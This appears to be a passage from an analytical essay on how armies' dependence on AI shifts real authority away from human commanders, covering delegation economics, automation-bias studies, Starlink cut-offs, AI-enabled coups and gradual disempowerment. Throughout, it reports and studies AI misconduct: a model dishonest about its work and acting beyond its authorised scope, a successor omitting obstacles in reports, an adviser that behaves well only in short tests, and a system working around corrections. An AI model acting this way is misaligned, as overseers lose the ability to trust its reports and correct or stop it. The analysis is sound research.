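OpenAI could also choose what to pause because it built and ran the models. It could stop one training run and continue another, or cut off a model's internet access while letting it work offline. An army that rents a platform may have much cruder options, depending on what the supplier has built into it. OpenAI's customers also kept their service, so the company did not lose the revenue from its existing products.

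Its leaders also had unusually strong reasons to stop. Lawmakers and technical experts were putting pressure on them, and the head of Anthropic was also calling for a slowdown, so pausing put their company at less of a competitive disadvantage. Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the company in August demanding action, and TechSpot wonders how much his letter influenced the first slowdown. A company under less pressure might have been just as able to stop but chosen not to.

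Both organisations nevertheless stopped using systems they valued, so heavy use of AI does not by itself remove leaders' power to stop using it. The Pentagon had other suppliers and six months to change over, while OpenAI stopped work that could wait. Premise 3 concerns leaders who have neither advantage, and we can infer little from these cases about what they would do.

OpenAI used AI during its second pause. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted training. It also uses automated investigators to examine what its models do, and it expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If OpenAI had to stop all its models at once, its staff would have to find the fault without these agents and investigators.

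## Who decides when people follow a machine's advice

OpenAI's leaders chose when to pause their models, but they relied partly on other models to find out what had gone wrong. People who get their information from a machine can keep the full right to decide and still have little influence on what happens. According to Premise 4, the strongest version of this idea, a system has real authority if it has discretion and its users cannot stop or overrule it without unacceptable consequences.

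### Formal and real authority

The idea of real authority comes from economics. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) contrasted it with *formal authority*, the right to decide, and attributed the gap between the two mainly to differences in information. A company's shareholders have formal authority over its directors, but top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. The people at the top keep their right to decide, but they know less about each project than the people below them.

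In the model, a superior and a subordinate look for a project worth doing. The superior finds out which project is best for her with probability *E*, and the subordinate finds out which one he prefers with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite whatever he recommends. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal because she might pick something worse herself. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

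Suppose the supply command's system finds a workable plan for 90 per cent of the problems it receives, so *e* is 0.9. If the staff can check 80 per cent of proposals well enough to choose for themselves, the system in effect decides 18 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.9). If staff cuts and haste lower the share they can check to 10 per cent, the system in effect decides 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), even though the general still signs every order.

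The same shift can happen without staff cuts. Officers who can properly check 80 proposals a day will cover 80 per cent of them if the system makes 100, but only 10 per cent if it makes 800. They work as hard as before, while the system in effect decides 648 cases a day instead of 18. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

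Aghion and Tirole thought a well-run firm would deliberately overload its managers somewhat. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, so a boss too busy to interfere gets better proposals. Ordinary software performs the same whether or not people overrule it, so an army that leaves its system unchecked saves labour but gains no extra initiative. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests that a similar incentive problem could arise with a machine that acts strategically, because it might withhold information that would help people overrule it. Whether it would do so depends on its own aims, but the formula for real authority doesn't require a system to have any.

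A system with real authority can also do little harm. If the general would have chosen the same plan 95 per cent of the time, a system that decides 81 per cent of cases goes against his wishes in only about 4 per cent of all cases (0.81 × 0.05). With 800 proposals in a day, that is about 32 orders he would have wanted changed. He may accept this, provided that none of the 32 is disastrous.

### When the superior should refuse

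The model assumes that an uninformed superior gains on average by accepting advice. If nine plans in ten are good and gain one unit each, while a bad plan loses five, accepting a plan unchecked gains 0.4 on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5), so she should accept. If a bad plan loses ten units, accepting loses 0.1 on average, so she should refuse. In that case the subordinate has no real authority over anything the superior cannot check.

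A superior may have a better option than refusing outright. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules out the harmful project. For example, the general could require every plan to show how much fuel each brigade would have left. But this works only if his staff can verify the figures, and they cannot if the figures come from the system they are trying to check.

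In the model, doing nothing causes no loss, but a supply command that sends no convoys leaves its brigades short of fuel. If that shortage would mean a loss of two units, the general should accept a plan that he expects to lose 0.1 units. Dependence therefore gives the system authority even when its advice does harm on average, because doing nothing would do more harm.

An informed superior can also lack control if she would lose more than she gained by overruling a decision. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who lets work begin without her approval and can reverse it only at a heavy loss. She steps in when the stakes are large and otherwise lets the decision stand, even when she knows she would have preferred another. Suppose the officers still check 80 per cent of proposals but would lose too much by overruling the system in half of the cases where both they and it have an answer. The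 system's share rises from 18 to 54 per cent (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). The officers lose control of these cases because the loss from acting on what they know would be too great, which connects premises 3 and 4.

The economists developed their theories with people in mind. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that such theories largely predate modern AI and proposes continually adjusting a system's authority as evidence about its performance comes in. The economists' reasoning applies reasonably well to software, because it depends only on who has the information and whose choice stands. But it treats the superior's information as her own, and a machine can influence that information too.

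### Facts, options and time

Advice can settle a decision before anyone approves it, often starting with the choice of which facts to present. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) lists sorting incoming cases and summarising long material among the main attractions of AI for managers, since both save attention. They also determine what a manager knows to worry about. If the supply command's system condenses 800 reports into a page, a quartermaster's complaint about an overflowing depot may never reach the general. Officers can also overestimate how well they check the system's advice. An officer who compares a convoy plan with stock records kept by the same system learns whether the plan matches the records, but not whether the fuel is there.

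The system may also draw up the options. Suppose forty convoy plans are feasible and the system shows an officer three. The officer can choose freely among them, but the system has already ruled out the other 37. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on the final decision. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Losing the Loop* that early military systems for intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the choices people perceive before any human review begins.

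*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) uses this difference to separate two kinds of military software. Some systems gather and display battlefield data, which improves a commander's awareness. Others suggest courses of action, which changes the options the commander considers. Drinkall's clearest example of the second kind is Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft operational plans and test them in automated war games, and he puts Maven in the same group. The distinction is useful but imprecise, because a display that leaves out one depot can rule out a plan as surely as a list of options that omits the plan.

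Asking the system for other options may not help much. Park gave commercial models and an open model 20 choices between two defensible actions, then described circumstances, such as a crisis, that favoured switching. The open model was much less able to change its recommendation after the training that developers use to instil values such as honesty and harm avoidance than before it, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The choices were management decisions, so little can be inferred about convoy plans in particular, but the result shows that a model can fail to recommend some options however users phrase the request.

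Finally, officers may have too little time to look for alternatives. Aghion and Tirole show that time pressure can lead even a careful superior to approve a proposal unread. Suppose an unchecked convoy plan is worth 80 per cent as much as the best one, officers need two hours on average to find the best one, and no fuel moves while they look. Checking is then worthwhile only if the plan will stay useful for more than eight hours.

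The eight-hour threshold comes from comparing what a short delay loses with what it may gain. Each hour of waiting loses 0.8 of the value the best plan would produce in an hour. Officers who check find that plan at a rate of 0.5 an hour, and it adds 0.2 for each of the *T* hours that remain. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if 0.5 × 0.2 × *T* is more than 0.8. If the system improves until its plans are worth 95 per cent of the best, the threshold rises to 38 hours. Officers therefore have less reason to check as the advice gets better or more urgent, and they can hand over most decisions this way without making any mistake.

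### An adviser that gains influence over time

Aghion and Tirole's basic model covers a single decision, but staff consult a system every day and their habits change. Oberman (2026) models this gradual change in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* and gives the example of a driver who starts by asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. The driver still has the same goals but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

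The model tracks reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round, a fraction δ of existing reliance fades, and a message can add a fraction η of whatever independence remains:

new reliance = (1 − δ) × old reliance + η × (1 − old reliance)

If η is 5 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, a user who starts with no reliance follows the advice 38 per cent of the time after ten rounds and 80 per cent after fifty. Reliance then levels off at about 83 per cent (0.05/0.06). No single message moves reliance by more than 5 percentage points, so someone checking the messages one at a time would find nothing alarming.

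Oberman then asks when an adviser that developers reward for users' approval would deliberately build reliance. He assumes that reliant users rate the same answer more highly. In his worked example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 at once and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, and each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before. In a conversation of 15 rounds, the later gains add up to only 0.097, so the adviser does best by simply being helpful. A sixteenth round brings the gains to 0.102, which is enough to make building reliance the better policy. The same adviser would therefore pass a test of 15 rounds but build reliance in longer conversations.

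Resetting the adviser's influence often enough removes this incentive. A fixed cap on the share of a user's behaviour that can follow the advice limits how much control the user can lose from then on. Neither measure undoes what people have already done on the system's advice.

The mathematics applies less widely than the driver example suggests. In the part of the model with the 15-round threshold, an ordinary helpful answer doesn't increase reliance, whereas the driver comes to rely on directions because they are helpful. Premise 4 needs only the driver's kind of reliance, which can develop even if the adviser doesn't seek approval. Oberman also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. The model includes no measurements of real users, so we can't use it to estimate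 how fast anyone's reliance grows.

### Experiments on trust and distrust

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when the evidence favours following it. Military history has examples of both. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Established practice had favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected its output.

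Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. The samples represented all adults except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which the researchers described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

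People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a tool but not enough to know its limits. The study provides little evidence about real experts, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 people correctly answered its questions testing knowledge of AI.

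In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough to work out the right answer. When the AI's advice in those rounds was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to match it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer if they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the adviser's description made little difference to the comparison group.

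This is encouraging for armies, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. Cadets choose to apply to West Point, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI familiar. The test also measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they missed a danger because the machine didn't flag it.

The results on distrust are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the easier AI rounds, but they acknowledge that this may partly reflect confidence in a first answer. The figure seems to greatly overstate distrust. Only about half the recommendations were correct, so rejecting correct advice in 45 per cent of all rounds would mean rejecting about nine in ten of the correct recommendations. The cadets had identified 77 per cent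 of aircraft correctly in practice, so many of those counted as rejecting good advice probably already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

The experiments differ greatly from work in a supply command or with Maven because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice. An analyst who first sees a picture with a yellow box already drawn around a lorry has no earlier judgement to compare with the machine's. Participants in the easier rounds could also check the advice against the picture. They correspond to Aghion and Tirole's informed superior, whereas premise 4 is mainly about uninformed people.

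Training can reduce automation bias without giving users more authority. An officer who knows that a system is right nine times in ten, and who cannot check its plan, may be reasonable to accept it. A good record can also make the bias worse, because users have less reason to keep checking a reliable system. Lyell and Coiera, in a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

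### Human control at machine speed

Armed forces often promise to keep a "human in the loop", a person who approves important actions before a machine carries them out. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that this control will be an illusion in intense, AI-enabled warfare. The title refers to a television comedy in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. The women hide the chocolates they can't wrap, and the supervisor, pleased that none got past unwrapped, orders the belt to go faster.

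Hill and Gerras expect a similar sequence in war. More sensors and autonomous weapons will require more decisions than people can make, and delays in one decision will make later ones out of date. The people responsible will then find ways to clear the backlog. They might combine many recommendations into one approval, accept advice without proper scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission so that it prompts them less often. Each of these lets the machine decide more, even though the decisions are still recorded as human.

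Their main evidence comes from Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said 36,000 targets were waiting. At ten minutes each, one officer would need 6,000 hours to review them. A hundred officers could do it in 60 hours, so the shortage of time is partly a shortage of staff. An army that wants informed approval can pay for more reviewers or accept fewer targets, but either choice gives up some of the advantage it bought the system for.

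Kahn and colleagues dispute the usual interpretation of Lavender. They write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, commanders set the policy in advance, even if their subordinates did little more than apply it.

That is close to what Annett and Giordano recommend for AI in general. They agree that final human approval comes too late, because by then algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they propose building a commander's intent into the software beforehand, as limits and priorities that govern every later choice. Elements such as the operation's purpose and the rules for using force would stay fixed, and the system would adapt to local conditions within them. *Losing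 the Loop* adds that high-risk actions should still wait for human approval.

Deciding in advance when to follow a machine can work very well. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because the flight computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots remain responsible but don't steer, and few people would say that the computer has taken authority from the Navy. The computer's designers knew exactly what they wanted it to do, which was to get the aircraft safely clear of the deck.

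A general can rarely specify his wishes so completely. He might order that no brigade fall below two days' fuel, and the system could obey for months. But if the enemy then destroys a bridge and one brigade has to go short, the order does not specify which. He could add a ranking of brigades, but a ranking made in March may be wrong by May. Annett and Giordano describe mathematical weights that would express his intent, but they neither show how to derive the weights from an order nor test whether a system using them would do what he wanted.

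Rules set in advance therefore answer Hill and Gerras best where a situation is fast but familiar. A missile defence crew can decide beforehand what to shoot at, without having to approve each shot. Supply planning is slower, so officers can intervene in some cases, but it raises more questions that nobody foresaw. The system has discretion over whatever the rules leave open, and officers who are too busy to notice those cases cannot step in to decide them.

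### Why electricity does not rule anyone

Kahn also compares AI to electricity because both serve many purposes. The comparison suggests a strong objection to premise 4. If extreme dependence on the power grid doesn't give the grid authority over anyone, an army's dependence on software should not give the software authority either.

The usual reply is that the grid lacks the discretion that premise 4 requires. We can test this reply on systems that seem to fall between a power grid and a general's staff.

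An army may depend on a satellite navigation signal almost as much as on electricity, but a receiver uses the signal only to work out where it is, not to choose where to go. One unit's use of the signal leaves no less for the others, so it does not need to be rationed. If the signal is wrong, convoys get lost, which is a serious failure but not a decision about where they should go. People who can degrade or withdraw the signal do have power over the army.

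**A route planner** has some discretion, because an officer names a destination and the planner chooses the way there. If two routes differ only by a few minutes, the choice hardly matters. If one crosses a weak bridge and the other passes through a village that the enemy may shell, the planner is choosing between risks that the officer might weigh differently. He can take back some of that choice by telling it to avoid villages. He still decides where the convoy goes and can see whether it arrives, so the planner's discretion is narrow.

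Suppose an army uses an AI system to allocate ammunition. The army has 900 tonnes, and three brigades each need 400 tonnes to attack. If the system is told to support the offensive, it could give each brigade 300 tonnes, which would leave none able to attack, or it could supply two brigades fully and give the third the remaining 100. Both allocations use all the ammunition and arguably follow the instruction, but the choice between them determines whether the offensive happens and which brigades fight it. If the general's staff cannot work out an alternative in time, the system has made one of the most important decisions of the campaign.

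The general could remove this discretion by ordering equal shares. The system would then have no authority over who gets how much, but the army would lose the judgement it bought the system for. Most commanders would probably want something in between, and the system would decide whatever they left open.

Drinkall's experiments suggest that a commander who follows a language model's advice may make very different decisions depending on the model. He ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for countries in conflict and chose from a list of actions. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. A commander who approved every proposal would have authorised nearly four times as many such strikes with Llama 3.1 as with Gemini 2.5, even if his orders were the same. These are older, general-purpose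 models without military safeguards, so the figures don't predict what a modern military system would do.

Discretion therefore depends more on the task than on the technology. Even on an electricity grid, somebody has to choose which districts lose power in a shortage. If operators handed that choice to software and could not check it in time, the software would have the same kind of authority as the ammunition system.

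Oberman measures power by what people could still secure for themselves whatever the adviser did. He takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who held that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere in his life at will, even if they never do. On this view, the general lacks control if he could not correct a bad allocation by the ammunition system, however good its allocations have been so far. This gives a reason to disagree with a defender of the system, who might argue that it does not rule the general because it does exactly what he wants.

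Pettit was writing about relations between people, and it is odd to call software a master. But control, as the dependence argument defines it, also depends on what people could do if something went wrong. A general whose system obeys him perfectly, but who has no way to correct it, lacks that control. He can easily overlook this because it has done him no harm so far.

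## Who holds the control that people lose

When a general can no longer correct his supply system, someone else may have gained the control he lost. The company that makes the system may be able to decide which operations go ahead. A political leader or an insider may use it to bypass everyone who could once refuse an order. The system may have aims of its own, or it may continue in a direction that nobody chose. People use "loss of control" for all four outcomes. Dependence makes each one harder to reverse, but isn't enough to cause any of them by itself.

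### The supplier

A supplier controls a customer when it is able and willing to withhold or alter a service, and the customer can neither force it to continue nor find a substitute in time. Dependence explains why the customer has no substitute, but not why the supplier would withhold or alter the service.

In the war in Ukraine, soldiers have used Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. According to The Insider, Starlink lets them control drones in real time and makes the drones harder to jam. In late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were advancing in the Kherson region, Musk reportedly told a senior engineer to cut coverage over areas held by Russian forces. *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (Mishchenko, 2025) reports that about a hundred terminals went offline, troops lost communications, and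 an attempt to encircle Russian forces at the town of Beryslav failed.

Reuters based this account on three people familiar with the order. SpaceX told Reuters (2025) that the report was "inaccurate" but did not identify any error, and Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing". The sources believed he feared Russia would respond with nuclear weapons, but the exact timing and length of the cut are unclear, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk Killed Starlink Over Ukraine, Hurting a Counteroffensive Against Russia*. The cut did not stop Ukraine from retaking the whole region west of the Dnipro river, including Beryslav, by 11 November, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*.

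If the sources are right, a supplier's wishes prevailed over those of the commanders who relied on it, at least for a time. A better-known incident from the same month is less clear. According to Snopes (2023), coverage around Crimea was already off, and Musk declined to enable it for a Ukrainian operation. Many people wrongly believe that he switched it off. He later said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from enabling it without the government's permission. On that account, the US government had as much power to block coverage as SpaceX did. Ukraine had also never had this coverage, so it could not have come to depend on it.

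In July 2025 a software failure took Starlink offline around the world for a few hours, including in Ukraine. An accident like this gives nobody control, although a drone pilot who loses the connection may not know or care whether someone cut it on purpose. It serves nobody's wishes, and nobody can offer to end it in return for something. But it does show the supplier how much harm deliberately refusing service would do.

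The clearest deliberate use of this power came in 2026, against Russia. Russian forces had been getting terminals through unofficial imports, and there is evidence that they were using them as early as 2024. The Insider reports that by 31 January Ukraine had introduced a limit that blocked the signal to any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, and that on 2 February it announced a "white list" of approved terminals. SpaceX then began to deactivate terminals in Ukraine that were not registered with the Ukrainian authorities, under an agreement described by Kolomychenko (2026).

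Ukraine and Russia disagree about how blocking Starlink terminals affected Russian forces. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that it had damaged their command and control and reduced their attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Russia's defence ministry said that two weeks without Starlink had not made its drone troops less effective. Both sides had reasons to misrepresent the effect. Russian military bloggers were outraged by the ministry's claim and reported that units had lost contact. Their complaints are better evidence because they embarrassed their own side. blue News describes both the ministry's claim and the bloggers' complaints. Kolomychenko argues that Russia can replace Starlink, so the damage may have been temporary.

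Ukraine got what it wanted this time only because SpaceX agreed, and the company can also disconnect Ukraine's army for the other side's benefit. Ukrainian soldiers also had to register their terminals to stay connected, and The Washington Times (2026) quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, saying that his team was still working through cases. By October, Ukraine was reporting restrictions on its own use of SpaceX's military service.

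Starlink only carries data, so SpaceX's power over a battle is mostly a veto. It can prevent an attack that needs communications, but it cannot choose a different attack. The maker of an AI system could do more. For example, it could favour one front over another with an update that slightly changed how the supply command's system ranked brigades, while the convoys kept leaving on time. Anthropic stated its limits on Claude openly, so the Pentagon could object and turn to other suppliers, but a customer that never discovered such an update would not know to object.

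The Pentagon would find it hard to rule out such a change. Toh and Mullins argue that it has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions because it mostly rents them. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives an example from 2025, when the Army warned that a communications system designed by Palantir and Anduril was a "black box". The Army could not tell whether unauthorised users could reach the system's applications and data. It also could not have known if either company had abused its position, though nobody has shown that either did. The Army has apparently reduced the problem since.

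### A leader or an insider

A leader who wants to turn an army against his own government needs many people to obey him. Any of them can refuse, warn a journalist or work slowly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. If systems loyal to one person replaced soldiers and officials, he would no longer need their cooperation. A head of state could openly order that the systems obey him alone, or an insider at the developer could secretly train the loyalty into a model that others then installed. A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself.

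Suppose a coup needs 40 officers to carry out unlawful orders, and each has a 95 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 40 obey is about 13 per cent (0.95⁴⁰). If software does the work of 36 of them, the leader needs only four officers, and the chance that all four obey is about 81 per cent (0.95⁴). Real officers watch one another, so one refusal may encourage others to refuse, or one success may deter them. The 81 per cent figure also depends on the software always obeying.

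Developers could instead train the software to refuse unlawful orders. A single system doing the work of 36 officers could then block the plan by itself, more reliably than the officers would have. Whether automation makes a coup easier or harder therefore depends on what the system refuses to do and who can change that. Someone has to decide what it refuses, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over whether a company should make that decision. An honest leader may therefore see a protection against disloyal leaders as interference by a supplier.

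Dependence gives a leader this power only if the system also follows his unlawful orders, other people cannot inspect or revoke his access, and the system does so much of the work that their refusal no longer matters. Maven is far from meeting the last condition, since pilots still fly the aircraft and drivers still deliver the fuel. But a leader might not need to replace them all. If one system carried every message, he could ensure that the officers most likely to refuse learned what was happening only after it was over.

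A leader who dismissed or bypassed the people who could have helped him check the AI system would put himself at risk, because he would have to trust it completely. If the system did not share his aims, he would have removed the main obstacle to it taking control for itself.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control more slowly, without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour and cooperation. A government that treats its citizens badly risks losing taxes, recruits and competent officials, and a company that treats its staff badly may lose them. If AI does the work, institutions have less reason to consider what people want, even if elections and laws don't change. Competition speeds this up, because an organisation that keeps relying on people may lose to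 one that doesn't.

In a comment on the paper, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said he thought this outcome implausible if developers could make each AI system do what they intend with few extra resources. He was more worried about small groups using AI to seize power. His objection is persuasive where ordinary people have capable systems of their own. They could ask these systems which policies threatened their influence and how to oppose those policies, and shareholders and voters would still have legal power over the institutions.

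The paper's reasoning suggests that obedient software does not by itself protect workers, because a company's system could do exactly what the company intends while the company stops needing them. A worker's own system might explain the problem perfectly and still give him nothing to bargain with. Much therefore depends on whether people keep enough property and votes to make up for their labour no longer being needed, which is more a question of politics than of software.

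Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people would lose their autonomy, the capacity to direct their own lives, even to an AI that acted in humanity's best interests. Once the AI's decisions were reliably better than theirs, people would have little reason to insist on their own, and institutions would come to resist human decisions. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who cannot manage them. People could then either act for themselves and get worse results, or submit to the AI's decisions.

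Krook assumes that nothing can compensate for a loss of autonomy, citing slave owners who claimed that the people they enslaved were happy. He is right that contentment does not prove freedom. But an army that relies on good software is in a very different position, because an officer who lets a system plan his convoys still decides how to live. The useful part of Krook's argument for an organisation is that getting good advice from a system does not make it any easier to work without that system.

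These arguments about society also need to be scaled down before they apply to a single army. The supply command may need its clerks less, which leaves the clerks with less power, but the army still needs parliament to approve its funding. Depending on one AI system would not make the army independent of the rest of the country unless much of the country had changed in the same way.

### The AI system

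An AI system can gain control only if it has aims that differ from its users' and persist from one task to the next, and enough access to act on them. Its users' dependence then gives it leverage, so it does not have to threaten anyone or disable the off switch. Five years after adoption, the supply command would lose 14 weeks' output by stopping its system. If the system had its own aims, it could divert almost that much output to them, in full view of the officers, before the commander would gain by stopping it. In the first weeks after adoption, it could have diverted only 0.2 weeks' output.

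Emerson's theory of power does not quite fit ordinary software, because ordinary software makes no demands of its users. An AI system with aims of its own could make demands, or act as if users had already agreed to them. The theory would then apply to it as directly as to a contractor.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra showed some of the behaviour that might lead towards this outcome, though it was far from it. In September 2026 the company abandoned the model's release, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and would push ahead without asking the user and sometimes use outside tools when that might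 be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which suggests that some of its overreach came from trying too hard to finish the task a user had given it. A model that overreaches in this way may do serious damage without wanting control of the organisation that uses it. The published account includes no figures for how often either problem occurred, and no mention of any lasting aim that the model pursued against its users.

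No one depended on the model either, so OpenAI could refuse to release it and accept a delay, which it did. The decision is therefore evidence that a developer kept control when doing so was fairly easy. An organisation that found the same faults in a system it had relied on for five years would have a much harder choice.

Dishonest reports are the more relevant fault for such an organisation, because they weaken the evidence its people need to justify stopping a system. Suppose the supply command's officers think a fault is 20 per cent likely and ask the system whether it has met any problems. A sound system would report none. If a faulty system is honest enough to report a problem 80 per cent of the time, a clean report should lower the officers' estimate to about 5 per cent (0.04/0.84). If it would report one only 20 per cent of the time, a clean report should lower the estimate only to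 about 17 per cent (0.16/0.96). Suppose also that, two years after adoption, the commander should stop the system if the chance of a fault is above 10 per cent. Officers who wrongly believed the system was honest would put the chance at 5 per cent instead of 17 and leave it running.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. The company's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the model for users' "hardest projects", whose results are also the hardest for users to check. A model can omit obstacles without having a hidden aim, but such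 omissions would make it harder for a user to notice one.

A system with its own aims can be hard to distinguish from one with bad instructions. Suppose the supply command's system sends fuel to nearby depots because its designers rewarded it for punctual deliveries. The officers could test it by forbidding the shortest trips. If the system then sends half-empty lorries, or records late deliveries as punctual, it is working around the correction, and further rules may only lead to further workarounds. A simple error, such as a wrong distance in a table, would disappear once someone corrected it. A system can pursue a badly chosen target in this way without wanting power, but the officers would have to treat it with some of the suspicion they would have towards one that did.

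### No one

People can also lose control without anyone gaining it. Suppose two brigades get 52 and 48 per cent of the fuel, and the system bases next week's shares on how much each used this week. The better-supplied brigade moves more and so uses more. If the ratio of its share to the other brigade's grows by a tenth each week, it will have about 74 per cent of the fuel after ten weeks. No supplier or leader intended this, and it was not the system's goal. If the staff notice but cannot redo the plan by hand, the system will keep allocating fuel in a way that they would change if they could.

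This drift meets the dependence argument's definition of loss of control. It also fits premise 4 because the system's choices stand, but a system can have real authority without gaining anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar drift in whole societies, in which competition moves institutions away from human interests without anyone directing them.

If the system instead crashes and no convoys leave, the officers have lost the ability to supply the army. This is *incapacity* rather than loss of control, because they have nothing left to direct, correct or stop. Similarly, nobody would say that a town in a power cut had lost control of the electricity company's software. A crash may do more harm than a drifting system would, but the officers do not face a choice about whether to tolerate it.

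The commander puts up with drift because he could not recover quickly from a halt. This weakness leads to loss of control while the system keeps running, and to incapacity if it fails by accident. Forster's characters experience both, since they put up with a faulty Machine until it stops.

### One system, four explanations

The officers who saw fuel going to the wrong depot at the start could not have worked out why by watching the convoys, which would take the same road to the same depot in each of four cases. The indispensable system could be obeying a commander who is secretly storing fuel to use against his government, or serving its maker, which wants a particular front to fail. It could also be pursuing its own aims, or have a broken sensor in a fuel tank.

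The officers could learn only a little from the pattern of errors. Misdirected fuel that always benefits one party looks deliberate, but a wrong map reference would also send fuel to the same place every time. Testing the off switch would not settle who holds control either, because the switch might work no matter who, if anyone, does. The officers would need to find out who can change the system's instructions, who has changed them, and what happens when the officers correct the system.

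| The system is | Who gains control | What would help | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the commander | The commander, at the expense of his government and staff | Officers and outside bodies who can see his orders and refuse them | Making the system more obedient to him |
| Secretly loyal to its maker | The maker | Tests by people independent of the maker, and a second supplier | Asking the maker to inspect it |
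| Pursuing its own aims | The system | Limits on its access, and checks using information it cannot alter | A stricter contract with the maker |
| Broken | No one | Repairs, spares and practice in working without it | A search for the culprit |

A system that faithfully follows a commander's orders may be harmless. If the orders are lawful and he can still correct the system, nobody has lost control. If his purpose is lawful but he cannot correct the system, he is the one who lacks control, even if it has faithfully followed his orders. Whether his government has lost control is a separate question, and the commander's own judgement is not a reliable answer to it.

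Bringing back the clerks and ledgers helps with three of the versions because it makes stopping the system less disruptive, whatever is wrong with it. It helps much less when the commander himself is the danger. If the clerks answer only to him and would do whatever he asked, they give him a second way of storing the fuel. They protect the government only if some of them would refuse or tell someone who could stop him.

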